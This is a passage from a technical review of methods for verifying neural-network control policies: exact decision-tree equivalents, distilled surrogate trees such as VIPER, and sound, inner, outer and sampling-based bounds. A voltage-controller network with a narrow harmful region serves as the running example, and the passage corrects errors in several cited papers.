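Many policies choose among a few actions instead of setting a number. The network scores each action, and the agent takes the one with the highest score. A ReLU network's scores change continuously with the input, but the chosen action can change abruptly, so a small error in an approximate analysis can lead to a different action. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023), later revised as *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees*, shows how to build an equivalent decision tree for such policies.

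The algorithm tracks the set of inputs that can reach each node and applies three rules in order. If some hidden neuron is on for some inputs in the set and off for others, the node tests the first such neuron. If every neuron's state is fixed but two different actions could each have the highest score somewhere in the set, the node tests which of the two scores is higher. Otherwise, one action has the highest score throughout the set, and the node becomes a leaf labelled with that action. The algorithm never adds a test with only one possible outcome, so there are no redundant tests to remove afterwards.

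Suppose the example network gave "stay connected" the score f(x) and "disconnect" a constant score of 0. The first rule would split the inputs at 0.700, 0.7005 and 0.701, and the second at 0.70025 and 0.70075. This gives the same six leaves as before, and this time two of them are labelled "disconnect". The scores are equal at 0.70025 and 0.70075, so the action there depends on how ties are broken. Chang and colleagues assume that the tree and the network share a fixed tie-breaking rule. Without one, the two could choose different actions at those readings and would not be strictly equivalent.

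They call their trees "soft decision trees", but each input follows only one branch at each node, whereas the term normally means trees that send each input down several branches with different weights. Each node applies a logistic function to its weighted sum and checks whether the result is above 0.5, which is equivalent to checking whether the sum is positive. They propose using the tree only for verification, while the network continues to control the system.

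### Other architectures and activation functions

RENTT, the algorithm of Monke and colleagues, builds branches only for the on/off patterns that occur in a data set, but its underlying theory is more general than that of NN2EQCDT. They treat each bias as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1, so a single recursion covers both weights and biases. They consider some earlier derivations incomplete because these left out the biases. Without the three hidden biases in the example network, all three neurons would switch on at 0, their contributions would cancel, and the dip would vanish.

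The recursion also allows activation functions with more than two straight pieces. A function that is flat, then rises, then is flat again has three pieces, so a node for such a neuron has three branches instead of two. A convolutional layer, which moves the same small set of weights across an image, is equivalent to one large matrix with many zeros and repeated entries, so the recursion applies to it unchanged. A max-pooling layer passes on only the largest value in a group. For this layer, the tree compares the values in pairs, which takes six comparisons for a group of four, or fewer if the tree needs to record only which value is largest.

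For a recurrent network, the tree has a question for each neuron at each time step. A network with 20 neurons that runs for 10 steps could have 200 questions on a single path. The tree describes how the network responds to a whole sequence of observations of a fixed length from a given starting state, so it does not describe an agent that runs indefinitely.

None of these constructions can represent a curved activation function exactly within the tree. Monke and colleagues say that one can replace the curve with many short straight pieces, but the tree is then only an approximation, and the number of pieces soon makes it unworkable. For the output layer, they leave the curved function out of the tree and apply it afterwards, much as Logemann and Veith do with tanh. This doesn't work for hidden layers, because the next test in the tree depends on the function's output. Policies with tanh in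 their hidden layers are common in reinforcement learning, so many trained agents have no exact tree of this kind.

*Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (Seidel and Borghoff, 2025) traces the activations for given input vectors, turns each trace into a decision path, and combines the paths into a tree. Despite the word "equivalent" in the title, the tree covers only the inputs that have been run through the network, as is also the case for RENTT in practice.

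### Reading a map in many dimensions

A map of an agent with two inputs can be drawn on a sheet of paper. With ten inputs, a leaf is a list of inequalities, each involving all ten inputs, and hardly anyone can picture the region they describe. Logemann and Veith offer two aids for understanding such regions.

The first is the *inner box*, the largest box that fits inside a region. A box gives each input its own lower and upper limit, independent of the others, so a person can read it like a table of tolerances. To find it, one looks for a lower corner x and side lengths y that solve

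maximise ln y₁ + … + ln yₙ, subject to Ax + A⁺y ≤ b,

where A⁺ is the matrix A with its negative entries set to zero. The sum of logarithms is largest when the volume of the box is largest. The condition tests only one corner of the box against each inequality, namely the corner where that inequality comes closest to failing. If this corner passes, the whole box does. (Logemann and Veith call this a linear program, but the logarithms make it a convex optimisation problem, which is still easy to solve.)

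Their example is a slanted parallelogram. The best box runs from −4 to 4 in one direction and from −2 to 2 in the other, and they report that it fills 59.4% of the region. The four inequalities they print give the region an area of 400/7, or about 57.1, which would make the figure 56%. Either way, over two fifths of the region lies outside the box.

In more dimensions the loss can be far greater. For example, if a region consists of all points whose n inputs are at least zero and add up to at most 1, the largest box inside it has sides of 1/n and fills n!/nⁿ of the region. That is 50% for two inputs and 0.036% for ten, the number of voltages that the solar inverter's agent observes. Every point in the box belongs to the region, but somebody who read only the boxes could miss nearly all of the region. Logemann and Veith acknowledge that the boxes are much smaller than the regions, and they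 suggest adding more boxes to cover what is left over, though this would make the overview more complicated.

The second aid is the *neighbourhood graph*. It has a vertex for each region and a line between any two regions that touch. In a closed loop, one observation is usually close to the next, so an agent moves through the map from neighbour to neighbour. If the functions on two neighbouring regions are very different, the agent's behaviour may change abruptly when it crosses between them. Logemann and Veith draw thicker lines between regions whose functions differ more. They also scale each vertex by the volume of its region and can add the path of a simulated run, with thicker lines for more frequent crossings. In their graph for the car in the valley, an engineer can follow the run from the region where it starts, across a steep region, to the large region where the car reaches its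 goal.

They measure the difference between two functions as 1 − |cos α|, where α is the angle between the vectors of the functions' coefficients, including the constants. They take the absolute value because they consider the direction of the vectors irrelevant, but the example network suggests that it matters. The network's sharpest turn is at 0.7005, in the middle of the harmful region, where the slope changes from −4000 to 4000. The vectors there are (−4000, 2801) and (4000, −2803), which point in almost exactly opposite directions, so the measure is less than one ten-millionth and the graph would show the two halves of the dip as practically the same function.

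The cosine also depends on where the sensor's scale begins. At 0.700, where the output starts to fall, it is 0.43. If the sensor reported its distance from 0.7005 instead, the network would behave the same, but the cosine at the 0.700 turn would be almost 1. The difference between the slopes is 4000 at 0.700 and 8000 at 0.7005 on either scale, so it would mark the turn that the cosine misses. An engineer would still have to notice the two vertices. If vertices were drawn in proportion to their regions, each of these would be 1/1,400 the size of the vertex for readings below 0.700.

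## The view that a readable approximate policy is enough if it replaces the network

An exact tree copies everything a network does, including its mistakes, and people can rarely read it. Some researchers therefore fit a much smaller policy to the network's behaviour, verify it, and let it control the system instead of the network. If the network would have disconnected a generator at some unusual reading, this no longer matters, because nobody runs the network. The approach follows Rudin's advice to use readable models for important decisions. It also meets the Oldenburg group's demand that an operator know the whole function that controls the system, since that function is now the small policy.

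The example network shows why this view is appealing. The one-leaf tree "stay connected" misdescribes the network at every harmful reading. But a one-line proof shows that the tree is a perfect controller if it replaces the network, because the generator should stay connected at every reading.

### How VIPER extracts a tree

The standard method is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. It is a form of distillation, which means training a simple model to imitate a complicated one. The obvious way to distil a policy is to record the network at work and fit a tree to the recording. This often fails, because the tree makes small mistakes that lead it into situations the network never got into, and the recording contains no advice for those. VIPER therefore lets the tree act and asks the network what it would have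 done:

1. The network controls the system for several runs, and the program records each state with the network's action.
2. The program draws a new sample from the recorded states, favouring those where a wrong action is costly, and fits a decision tree to it.
3. The tree controls the system for the next runs. The program labels each state that the tree reaches with the network's action and adds these pairs to the data.
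4. The program fits a new tree to a weighted sample of all the data so far, and repeats steps 3 and 4. At the end it keeps the tree that did best in cross-validation.

The weight of a state s in the sampling is

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a).

V(s) is the expected total reward if the network acts from s onwards. Q(s, a) is the expected total if the agent takes action a first and the network acts after that. The weight is therefore how much expected reward the agent loses by taking the worst possible action once in s. Suppose an agent balancing a pole can still earn a reward of 100. The weight is about 0 when the pole is upright, because the network can recover from one bad push, and close to 100 when the pole is about to tip over, because one bad push may lose nearly all of that reward.

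In the video game Pong, the weighting made the trees about ten times smaller. VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, whereas the same procedure without weights needed 7,967. But the weighting can only help with states that some run has reached.

### A proof, and the mistake it found

Bastani and colleagues could not prove that their Pong tree always wins, because they had no model of how the game responds. But they could check how far the inputs can move from a given state before the tree changes its action, which took under three seconds for each of five states. For a network trained on the same inputs, the verification tool Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds on four of the states and produced no answer for the fifth after an hour.

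They then built a toy version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes, which got a perfect score in 50 games. The rules of the toy game and the tree are both linear in pieces, so "the paddle never misses" can be written as a formula made of linear inequalities. It is enough to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within a fixed number of steps, since the argument then repeats for ever. (The proof assumes a minimum vertical speed, as otherwise a ball could take arbitrarily long to come down.)

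The solver found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle, swinging back and forth, misses it. Bastani and colleagues examined this case and found a part of the state space where the tree chose a clearly bad action. They added a question at the top of the tree to handle those states, ran the solver again, and proved that the repaired tree never loses. A slightly longer paddle also solved the problem. Each check took less than five seconds.

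This is the best evidence for the approach. Fifty perfect games had not revealed the mistake, but verification found it in seconds, and a person could repair it by hand. It is also a warning, because distillation introduced a mistake that the original network did not make. Bastani and colleagues add that they have no way of knowing whether the network has failures of its own.

Their result for cart-pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, is weaker. A tree with a single question and two leaves got a perfect score over 200 steps, but the proof that the pole stays up covers only the first ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. They also wanted to prove that the cart and pole settle at the goal position, but neither the tree nor the network had this property. To get a tree that did, they had to distil a conventional controller instead of the network.

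### Choosing the states to imitate

Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models*, compared three ways of choosing the states on which a tree learns. The first uses states from the network's own runs. The second draws random points from a box around those states. The third, which resembles VIPER without the weights, lets the best tree so far act and has the network label some of the states the tree reaches. Each method used 30,000 samples on seven control tasks.

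Only the iterative method solved all seven tasks with trees of at most ten levels. The smallest depths that solved each task add up to 18 for this method, at least 35 for the random box and at least 37 for the network's own runs. These figures are for trees whose questions may combine several inputs. The iterative method took roughly ten times as long as the first method, but still well under an hour per task.

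The network's own runs are poor training data for the readable policy because a good network spends most of its time in a few good states. A network that has learned to swing up a pendulum does so quickly and then holds it upright, so the data contain thousands of nearly identical upright positions and few examples of recovering from a bad one. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distilled about 40,000 small policies and found that imitating only the network's own runs worked worse than also labelling the states that the distilled policy reached.

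Random points have the opposite problem. In the task where a car must climb out of a valley, Engelhardt and colleagues plotted the network's action for every position and velocity. The network behaved oddly in some regions that none of its runs visited, including one where it accelerates right for no apparent reason. The random points included some from that region, so the tree learned the odd actions and got worse. The iterative method never sampled there. It produced a tree with one question, which essentially tells the car to push in the direction it is already moving. This tree solves the task with 5 parameters, compared with 134,656 for the network.

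Losing the network's odd patches is an advantage if the tree replaces the network. In several tasks the trees even scored higher than the networks they approximated. Engelhardt and colleagues think this is probably because the trees were too simple to copy the networks' mistakes. But if the network stays in control, a safety engineer needs to find those patches, and the tree doesn't show them.

### If the network stays in control

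If the network stays in use, a proof about a surrogate doesn't apply to the network until somebody shows that the disagreements between the two are harmless, and a fidelity figure isn't enough to show that.

The one-leaf tree has a fidelity of 99.95%. Among 20,000 random readings from the whole interval, about ten would fall in the harmful region, so the test data would probably include harmful cases, but the percentage would hide them. Fidelity also depends on the distribution of the readings. If they all lay between 0.700 and 0.701, the same tree's fidelity would be 50%.

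Fidelity also weights all disagreements equally. Bastani and colleagues give the example of a corridor with the largest prize down a side passage near the left end and a slightly smaller prize at the right end. The teacher walks left and turns into the passage. A student that always walks left agrees with the teacher everywhere except at the turning but wins nothing, while one that always walks right disagrees at almost every step and still wins the slightly smaller prize.

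In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) tried to carry a proof over from trees to networks. Their networks control a team of drones that exchange messages while looking for three targets on a 20-by-20 grid. For each drone, they fitted a tree of depth 15 to 100,000 state-action pairs. Each tree had about 1,800 internal nodes, and its fidelity on fresh data was 97.9% for a team of five. Trees fitted to the raw observations reached only 78.2%, and the improvement came from features that Farooq and Iqbal designed themselves, such as the distance to the nearest target.

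They then translated the trees into a probabilistic model and used a program called PRISM to check 18 properties. Sixteen held, including all five safety properties. The calculated probability of a collision was 0.3%, below the permitted 1%. The two properties that failed concerned how often the drones found all the targets and how well they divided up the work.

These results hold for the probabilistic model, which differs even from the trees. At each leaf, the model takes the tree's action with a probability that averages 0.94, and otherwise takes a random one. To keep the calculation manageable, it also includes only two drones at a time and represents the others by statistics from 1,000 simulated runs. So the proof would not fully apply even if the trees controlled the drones. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge this and do not claim that their figures are guaranteed upper limits.

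They do derive a bound that would connect tree and network. If the two disagree with probability ε at each step, the chance that they ever disagree during an episode of H steps is at most Hε, so

p(network) ≤ p(tree) + Hε,

where p is the probability of something bad happening. With 200 steps and ε = 0.021, the right-hand side is about 4.2. No probability exceeds 1, so the bound is useless here, as they acknowledge. To keep the bound on collisions below 1%, the fidelity would have to be at least 99.9965%. Even the 99.95% of the one-leaf tree would add ten percentage points.

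Farooq and Iqbal therefore tested the networks directly. Collisions occurred in 0.2% of 10,000 simulated episodes, close to the 0.3% calculated from the trees. Only 7% of the disagreements between trees and networks arose when another drone was within two cells, which helps to explain why the safety figures were similar. These results are reassuring about ordinary flights, but the evidence about the networks comes from the simulation and does not depend on the trees.

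One of their safety margins is also wrong. For seven drones, they add up the possible errors over all 21 pairs, get 1.68 percentage points, and say this leaves the total well below the 1% limit. But that possible error alone exceeds the limit, and adding it to their estimate of 0.41% gives a worst case of about 2.1%.

An engineer can also keep the network but restrict its actions. *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (Mern, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes one method. A program simulates the network many times from the current state and builds a tree of the resulting action sequences. During operation, the network may choose only among the actions that the tree allows next, so an operator can see all the possible plans in advance. If no simulated reading falls in the dip of the example network, the tree contains only "stay connected", and the network can't disconnect the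 generator even at 0.7005. If one does, the tree may include "disconnect", and the operator can see that in advance. The tree limits the network's actions but does not guarantee that an allowed action is safe in the state where the network takes it.

### What replacement costs

Replacing the network can also remove rare but necessary behaviour. Suppose readings between 0.70025 and 0.70075 meant a short circuit, so that disconnecting was the correct response. The one-leaf tree would then be dangerous, and verification would reveal this only if an engineer had specified the requirement to disconnect. This is a serious problem for the Oldenburg group, because a small tree may well drop an unexpected but useful strategy that the agent rarely uses.

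The loss in ordinary performance varies widely between tasks. On simple control tasks, the small policies of Kohler and colleagues almost always matched their teachers. On simulated robots and Atari games they fell short on average, though some policies solved Pong (20 inputs) and a running robot task (17 inputs). None solved Seaquest, a game with 180 inputs. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how simple a good policy could be. However, the trees were limited to 128 nodes, so larger ones might do better, and only about 400 of the 40,000 policies were for Atari games.

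Larger trees lose less reward but are harder to read. For a similar running robot, Bastani and colleagues got a reward of 4,014 from a tree with 9,757 nodes, 4% less than the network's 4,189. A computer may be able to verify a tree of that size, but nobody will understand it by reading it.

Replacement therefore looks practical when the policy has perhaps twenty inputs or fewer, the inputs are meaningful quantities such as positions or voltages, and the engineer has a good enough model of the environment to prove properties of the closed loop. The pixels of a camera image are not meaningful quantities in this sense. In the Atari experiments, a separate program first turned the picture into positions and speeds, and a proof about the tree does not cover that program's mistakes.

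A small policy also makes it easier for other people to check a published result. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) used a network to guide a search for short programs that could drive a simulated racing car. It also included programs for simpler tasks. When Engelhardt and colleagues typed these in and ran them, the cart-pole program scored 47, although Verma and colleagues had reported 183 and 143 for two versions of their method. The program for the car in the valley worked only after Engelhardt and colleagues swapped two actions, which had presumably been misprinted. People can also edit such programs by hand, which *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents as a main advantage of its distilled trees.

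### Policies designed for verification

Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues, in *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*, use networks rather than decision trees. Each hidden neuron in these networks computes only "and" or "or". They trained the networks to imitate ordinary ones on 26 planning problems and gave a verification program 24 hours for each. The program finished on 5 of the ordinary networks, 12 of the networks trained to copy the ordinary network's chosen action, and 16 of those trained to copy its scores for all actions.

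Most of these answers were "unsafe". Of the 12 students that copied actions, only one was safe, and of the 16 that copied scores, four were. The students that copied scores also reached the goal in only 57% of runs on average, compared with 83% for the teachers. One student was proved safe although its teacher was not, so imitation can remove faults as well as add them. But easier verification mostly helped the researchers find out sooner that a policy was unsafe, which is useful but doesn't give an operator a policy to use.

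An engineer can also train a readable policy directly instead of distilling it from a network. In *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, Tian, Zhi and colleagues object to distillation because nothing guarantees that the extracted policy equals the network. They divide the state space into boxes before training, and a network then learns one linear control law for each box by ordinary reinforcement learning. The laws they read off after training are an exact map of the trained policy, with the number of regions the engineer chose.

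On the eight tasks tested, these policies earned about as much reward as ordinary networks, and verification was up to 438 times faster. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, calculating bounds on its movement over 15 steps took about 18 minutes, whereas two tools for ordinary networks had completed only two steps after two hours. The number of boxes could become a problem on harder tasks, since dividing each of 12 variables in half gives 4,096 boxes. The quadrotor result doesn't show whether this happens, because a single linear law for the whole state space was enough to reach the required reward.

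## The view that guaranteed bounds do the work of an exact map

Ruling out harm requires complete coverage but not exactness, so builders of verification tools compute sound bounds and refine them only where they are too loose to settle the question. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes computing exactly which inputs lead to a given set of outputs as intractable for large networks, because there are too many on/off patterns to treat separately.

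A sound bound accounts for a harmful region no matter how small the region is. If the dip in the example network were a million times narrower, every sound bound for readings between 0 and 1 would still include −1, because the network outputs −1 somewhere in that range. The drawback is false alarms, and most of the work in this field aims to eliminate them with little computation.

### The test that proves safety

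If R is the computed set of outputs on a set of inputs X, and Y is again the set of unsafe outputs, then a bound proves X safe when R and Y share no members, and wholly unsafe when R lies inside Y. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) uses the first test to find safe inputs and the second to find unsafe ones.

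The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues instead defines a violation as occurring if and only if R lies inside Y, the set of unsafe outputs. Taken literally, this definition finds no violation in the example network, because the network's outputs run from −1 to 1 and are not all negative, even though the reading 0.7005 disconnects the generator. The survey's other definition, under which there is a violation if any single input leads to an unsafe output, correctly finds one.

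The slip probably comes from using Y to mean two different things. *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (Marzari, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines Y as the set of desired outputs, so R ⊆ Y does prove that the policy behaves well on all of X. The survey's robot example also lists the desired outputs under Y. Anyone who uses a test from this literature should first check which outputs Y contains.

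For a policy that picks the highest-scoring action, the bound should be on the difference between two scores. ProVe, which Mazouni and colleagues review, instead divides the inputs until the ranges of the separate scores no longer overlap. Suppose one score varies between 0 and 10 and the other is always 1 higher. The ranges 0 to 10 and 1 to 11 overlap, even though the policy always picks the second action. An extra output neuron that subtracts one score from the other would show this immediately. Marzari, Corsi and their co-authors add such a neuron before starting their analysis.

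### From intervals to linear bounds

Interval propagation takes little compute because it handles each neuron separately, but for the same reason it does not account for the fact that all the neurons receive the same input. For readings between 0.75 and 1, the example network always outputs 1. Interval propagation gives a range of −1999 to 2001, because it can combine the first neuron's value at a reading of 1 with the second neuron's value at a reading of 0.75.

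One remedy is to keep the input as a symbol throughout the calculation. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) does this with *zonotopes*, sets of the form c + Gβ, where c is a centre, G is a matrix and each entry of β ranges from −1 to 1. Readings from 0.75 to 1 can be written as 0.875 + 0.125β. All three neurons of the example network are on throughout this range, and they output 0.175 + 0.125β, 0.1745 + 0.125β and 0.174 + 0.125β. Multiplying by the output weights turns the β terms into −500β, 1000β and −500β, which cancel, so the bound is exactly 1.

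This works without loss only while every neuron is certainly on or certainly off. If the sum h entering a neuron may lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, the ReLU has a kink in that range, and the program has to enclose it between two straight lines:

αh ≤ r(h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l), with any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the kink, and the program can choose its slope α to suit the property being checked. Bounding the ReLU between two lines like this is called *linear relaxation*. The program works back from the output to the input, combining these lines into two linear functions of the input, one that is never above the network's output and one that is never below it.

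The table compares the two kinds of bound on the example network, with the best choice of α in each case:

| Inputs | True outputs | Interval bound | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | −2395 to 2397 | −1677 to 1678 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | −1 to 1 | −2395 to 2397 | −960 to 960 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | −1 to 1 | −395 to 397 | −317 to 318 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1 | −1999 to 2001 | 1 |

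Linear relaxation is hardly more useful than interval propagation over the whole interval, since neither is conclusive there. The important difference is in the last row, where the linear bound clears a quarter of the inputs and the interval bound clears none.

### Splitting until the bound decides

*Branch and bound* splits the inputs wherever the bound is inconclusive and computes a new bound for each piece. With linear bounds and repeated halving, the example network needs ten splits to leave a single undecided piece, from about 0.7002 to 0.7012. By then the program has proved the other 99.9% of the inputs safe. If the engineer runs the real network at the midpoint of the last piece, about 0.70068, it returns −0.27, a genuine violation that settles whether the network is safe at every input.

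With interval bounds, the same procedure clears the readings below 0.700 just as easily but is much less efficient above 0.701, where the network's output is constant. On a piece of width w in that range, the lower interval bound is 1 − 8000w, so no piece may be wider than 1/8000, and the program would need about 2,400 pieces to clear the range.

A program can also split on a neuron instead of an input. It handles the inputs that switch the neuron on separately from those that switch it off, and the neuron is exactly linear in each case. Splitting the example network on its first neuron divides the readings at 0.700. The bounds then prove the lower range safe without further splitting. In the upper range, the lower bound rises from −1677 to about −3, compared with a true minimum of −1. Splitting on the other two neurons too gives four pieces, which are the four rows of the exact map.

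Often the program can stop much sooner. Suppose the output weights of the example network were a quarter as large, so that the dip only went down to 0.5 and the network was safe. Again split on the first neuron, and write y for x − 0.700. In the upper half the output is

1 − 1000y + 2000·r(y − 0.0005) − 1000·r(y − 0.001).

The second neuron's output is at least 0.999(y − 0.0005), and the third's is at most (0.299/0.3)y. Substituting these bounds gives a network output of at least 0.001 + 1.33y, which is positive for every reading in the upper half. One split and two bounds are therefore enough to prove the network safe. The upper half contains three of the exact map's four regions, but the proof does not require distinguishing between them.

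This small calculation illustrates the main argument for bounds. In a real network, a single piece of the input space may cover a vast number of linear regions, and if the output stays well away from the unsafe set, one bound shows that all of them are safe. The program has to examine more closely only the pieces whose outputs may come near the unsafe set. This would save little computation for a policy whose outputs are close to the limit nearly everywhere.

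### Soundness, completeness and the scale between them

A verification method is *sound* if every verdict it gives is correct, and *complete* if it always reaches a verdict. A single linear bound over all the inputs is sound but incomplete. Splitting on neurons makes the method complete. A network has finitely many neurons, so the program can eventually fix the state of every one, and the bound is then exact because nothing is left to relax. Zhang and co-authors prove this for quantitative questions, such as whether at least 90% of the inputs lead to a permitted output.

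For splitting on inputs, the proof covers only soundness. In the example network, repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1 never lands exactly on 0.700, so there is always one piece, however narrow, in which the first neuron may be on or off. This matters if the engineer wants the exact size of a region, but rarely for a yes-or-no question, since the bounds tighten as the pieces shrink.

Exact and approximate methods are therefore two ends of a scale. At one end, the program computes a single bound, which may be inconclusive. At the other, it splits on every neuron and recovers the linear regions of the exact map. A complete method splits on only as many neurons as the question requires, though in the worst case it must split on all of them. The survey by Marzari and colleagues marks several well-known tools as complete only when they branch exhaustively or use a linear programming solver.

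The choice of split depends on the number of inputs, because halving the range of each one doubles the number of pieces. Zhang and his co-authors recommend splitting on inputs when there are few, as with many reinforcement learning agents, and splitting on neurons for larger problems such as image classification.

Bounds can also deal with sequences of decisions. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, group the states of a planning problem by simple conditions such as x ≤ y. They draw an arrow from one group to another if the policy's action leads from at least one state in the first to a state in the second. If no chain of arrows leads from the starting states to an unsafe state, the policy is safe. A chain that does may be a false alarm, because the state where one arrow ends need not be the state where the next begins.

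To check an arrow exactly, a solver has to account for the whole network, so Vinzent and his co-authors try easier tests first, for example by letting whole-number variables take any real value. If the solver finds no suitable state even then, the arrow doesn't exist and the exact test is unnecessary. Without such shortcuts their method was impractical. A person still has to supply the conditions that define the groups, which Mazouni and colleagues regard as considerable extra effort.

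An engineer can also train a policy to have tight bounds. During training, Wendl and colleagues surround each observed state with a small box, compute a set containing every action the network could choose for states in that box, and penalise the size of the set. They could verify the resulting agents for input disturbances up to nine times larger than they could for agents trained the ordinary way. The penalty applies only around states observed in training, so it doesn't address odd behaviour far from them. An engineer still has to bound the finished network over all its permitted inputs.

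### Outer bounds on the harmful inputs

An engineer who knows that a violation exists will want to know which inputs cause it, so she has to work backwards from the unsafe outputs to their preimage, the set of inputs that produce them. The same methods work for any set of outputs, harmful or not. Zhang and his co-authors, for example, describe finding every car position at which a controller steers left. For a policy with a handful of actions, an engineer could request the region for each action and get an overview of the whole policy without suspecting anything in particular. That meets part of the Oldenburg group's demand for a method that can reveal unknown unknowns.

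Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, compute an *outer bound*, a region guaranteed to contain every unsafe input (one whose output is unsafe) and possibly some safe ones. For a chosen direction c, they want the smallest value of c·x over all unsafe inputs x. Finding this value exactly is hard, so they replace each ReLU with its linear relaxation and compute a lower bound instead. All unsafe inputs then lie on one side of the flat boundary where c·x equals that lower bound. Repeating this for several directions encloses them.

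The algorithm, INVPROP, also uses the unsafe outputs to tighten the bounds inside the network, because it can ignore any neuron value that is incompatible with an unsafe output. Tighter bounds on the neurons give tighter bounds on the inputs, which in turn tighten the bounds on the neurons, so the algorithm repeats the process several times.

In the example network, the relaxed problem over the whole interval places the harmful readings between 0.0004 and 0.9998, which rules out almost nothing. Splitting on the first neuron shows that the part below 0.700 contains no harmful readings. In the other part, the first round gives limits of 0.7001 and 0.925. The second round starts from these limits and gives 0.7002 and 0.861. After fewer than twenty rounds, the limits are 0.70025 and 0.70075, the exact edges of the harmful region.

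To save time, Kotha and his co-authors use the *dual* of these linear programs instead of solving them directly. Every permitted choice of the dual's multipliers gives a valid limit, and better choices give tighter limits. The computation can therefore stop at any point without losing the guarantee.

An outer bound contains every harmful region, so if it is empty, the policy is safe. But it may also contain many harmless inputs, especially if there are several harmful regions far apart, because each enclosure is convex and fills the gaps between them. In one test, the outer region was 4.39 times as large as the true one. Dividing the input space into four parts and enclosing the harmful inputs in each part separately reduced the ratio to 1.14. Kotha and his co-authors warn that their way of dividing the input space might not scale to problems with many input variables.

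### Inner bounds and what they can leave out

An *inner bound* is a region in which every input is guaranteed to be unsafe, though there may be unsafe inputs elsewhere. PREMAP, the program of Zhang and colleagues, can compute both inner and outer bounds. Suppose an input x produces an output in the chosen set exactly when g(x) is at least zero. Linear relaxation gives one linear function below g and another above it. Wherever the lower function is at least zero, g must be too, so these inputs form an inner bound. The inputs where the upper function is at least zero form an outer bound, because g is negative everywhere else.

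PREMAP then splits the inputs and repeats the calculation on each piece. According to *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025), the linear bounds determine which pieces lie inside the preimage and which lie outside. The program produces a collection of non-overlapping polytopes and can stop at any time with a valid answer.

In the example network, half of the piece from 0.700 to 0.701 is harmful. On this piece, the first neuron is on, the third is off, and the second is undecided. The upper line for the second neuron is 0.5y, where y is again x − 0.700, so the network's output is at most 1 − 4000y + 8000 × 0.5y = 1. This bound is correct, but it doesn't show that any reading is harmful, so the inner bound is empty. The outer bound from the same relaxation, with α = 0, runs from 0.70025 to 0.701 and contains the whole harmful region. One more split, on the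 second neuron, makes both bounds exact.

An empty inner bound on the harmful inputs does not show that there are none. To avoid missing harmful inputs, an engineer can instead compute an inner bound on the safe inputs. Every input in that bound is certainly safe, so any harmful inputs must lie outside it, and its complement is an outer bound on the harmful inputs. Whether the same program is safe or dangerous to rely on therefore depends on whether the engineer gives it the safe outputs or the harmful ones.

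PREMAP's use of random samples adds to the difficulty. The program uses them to estimate how much of the preimage its polytopes still miss in each piece, and it splits the piece with the largest gap first. The samples only guide the search, so they can't make the polytopes wrong, but they can make the program stop too soon. In their experiments, Zhang and his co-authors set the target as a share of the preimage's estimated volume. With 1,000 random readings from the example network's whole interval, there is a 61% chance that none falls in the harmful region. The estimated volume and the target would then both be zero, and a program computing an inner bound on the harmful readings would stop at once without returning any polytopes. For the same reason, a coverage figure such as 90% is an estimate, and may leave out small regions that no sample reached.

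### Statistical estimates of the safe region

Two further methods trade certainty for speed. The first, ε-ProVe, which Marzari and colleagues present in *Enumerating Safe Regions*, draws n random inputs from a box, runs the network on them, and takes the smallest and largest outputs as the range for the whole box. It counts the box as safe if the smallest output is at least zero, and as unsafe if the largest is negative. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats the test on each part.

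The sampled range is almost always narrower than the true range, so this is the reverse of a sound bound. The guarantee comes from a statistical result that Wilks published in 1942. With confidence α, at least a fraction R of all further random inputs will give an output no smaller than the smallest one in the sample, where

α = 1 − Rⁿ.

(This α is unrelated to the slope in the linear relaxation.) To be 99% confident that at least 99.9% of a box is safe, one needs 4,603 samples, all with safe outputs. The formula can be used without any knowledge of the network, so the method is very general.

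ε-ProVe's guarantee also leaves room for the kind of region that worries the Oldenburg group. If the program starts with the whole interval of the example network and draws 4,603 readings, the chance that all of them miss the harmful region is 0.9995⁴⁶⁰³, or about 10%. In about one run in ten, it would therefore declare every reading from 0 to 1 safe. The guarantee would still hold, because it requires only 99.9% of the readings to be safe and 99.95% are. It also concerns a share of the input space, not the visit probability.

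Marzari, Corsi and their co-authors explain the method with a toy network. They take only two samples, whose outputs are 5 and 8, and conclude that the region is "completely safe". They confirm this for the toy network by looking at the outputs directly. But by their formula, two safe samples are only enough to conclude with 99% confidence that at least a tenth of the region is safe.

The second method is RF-ProVe, from *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025). It uses a random forest, a collection of decision trees fitted to random samples, to propose boxes that seem to belong to the preimage, and then refines them with new samples. It gives statistical guarantees on how pure the boxes are and how much of the preimage they cover together.

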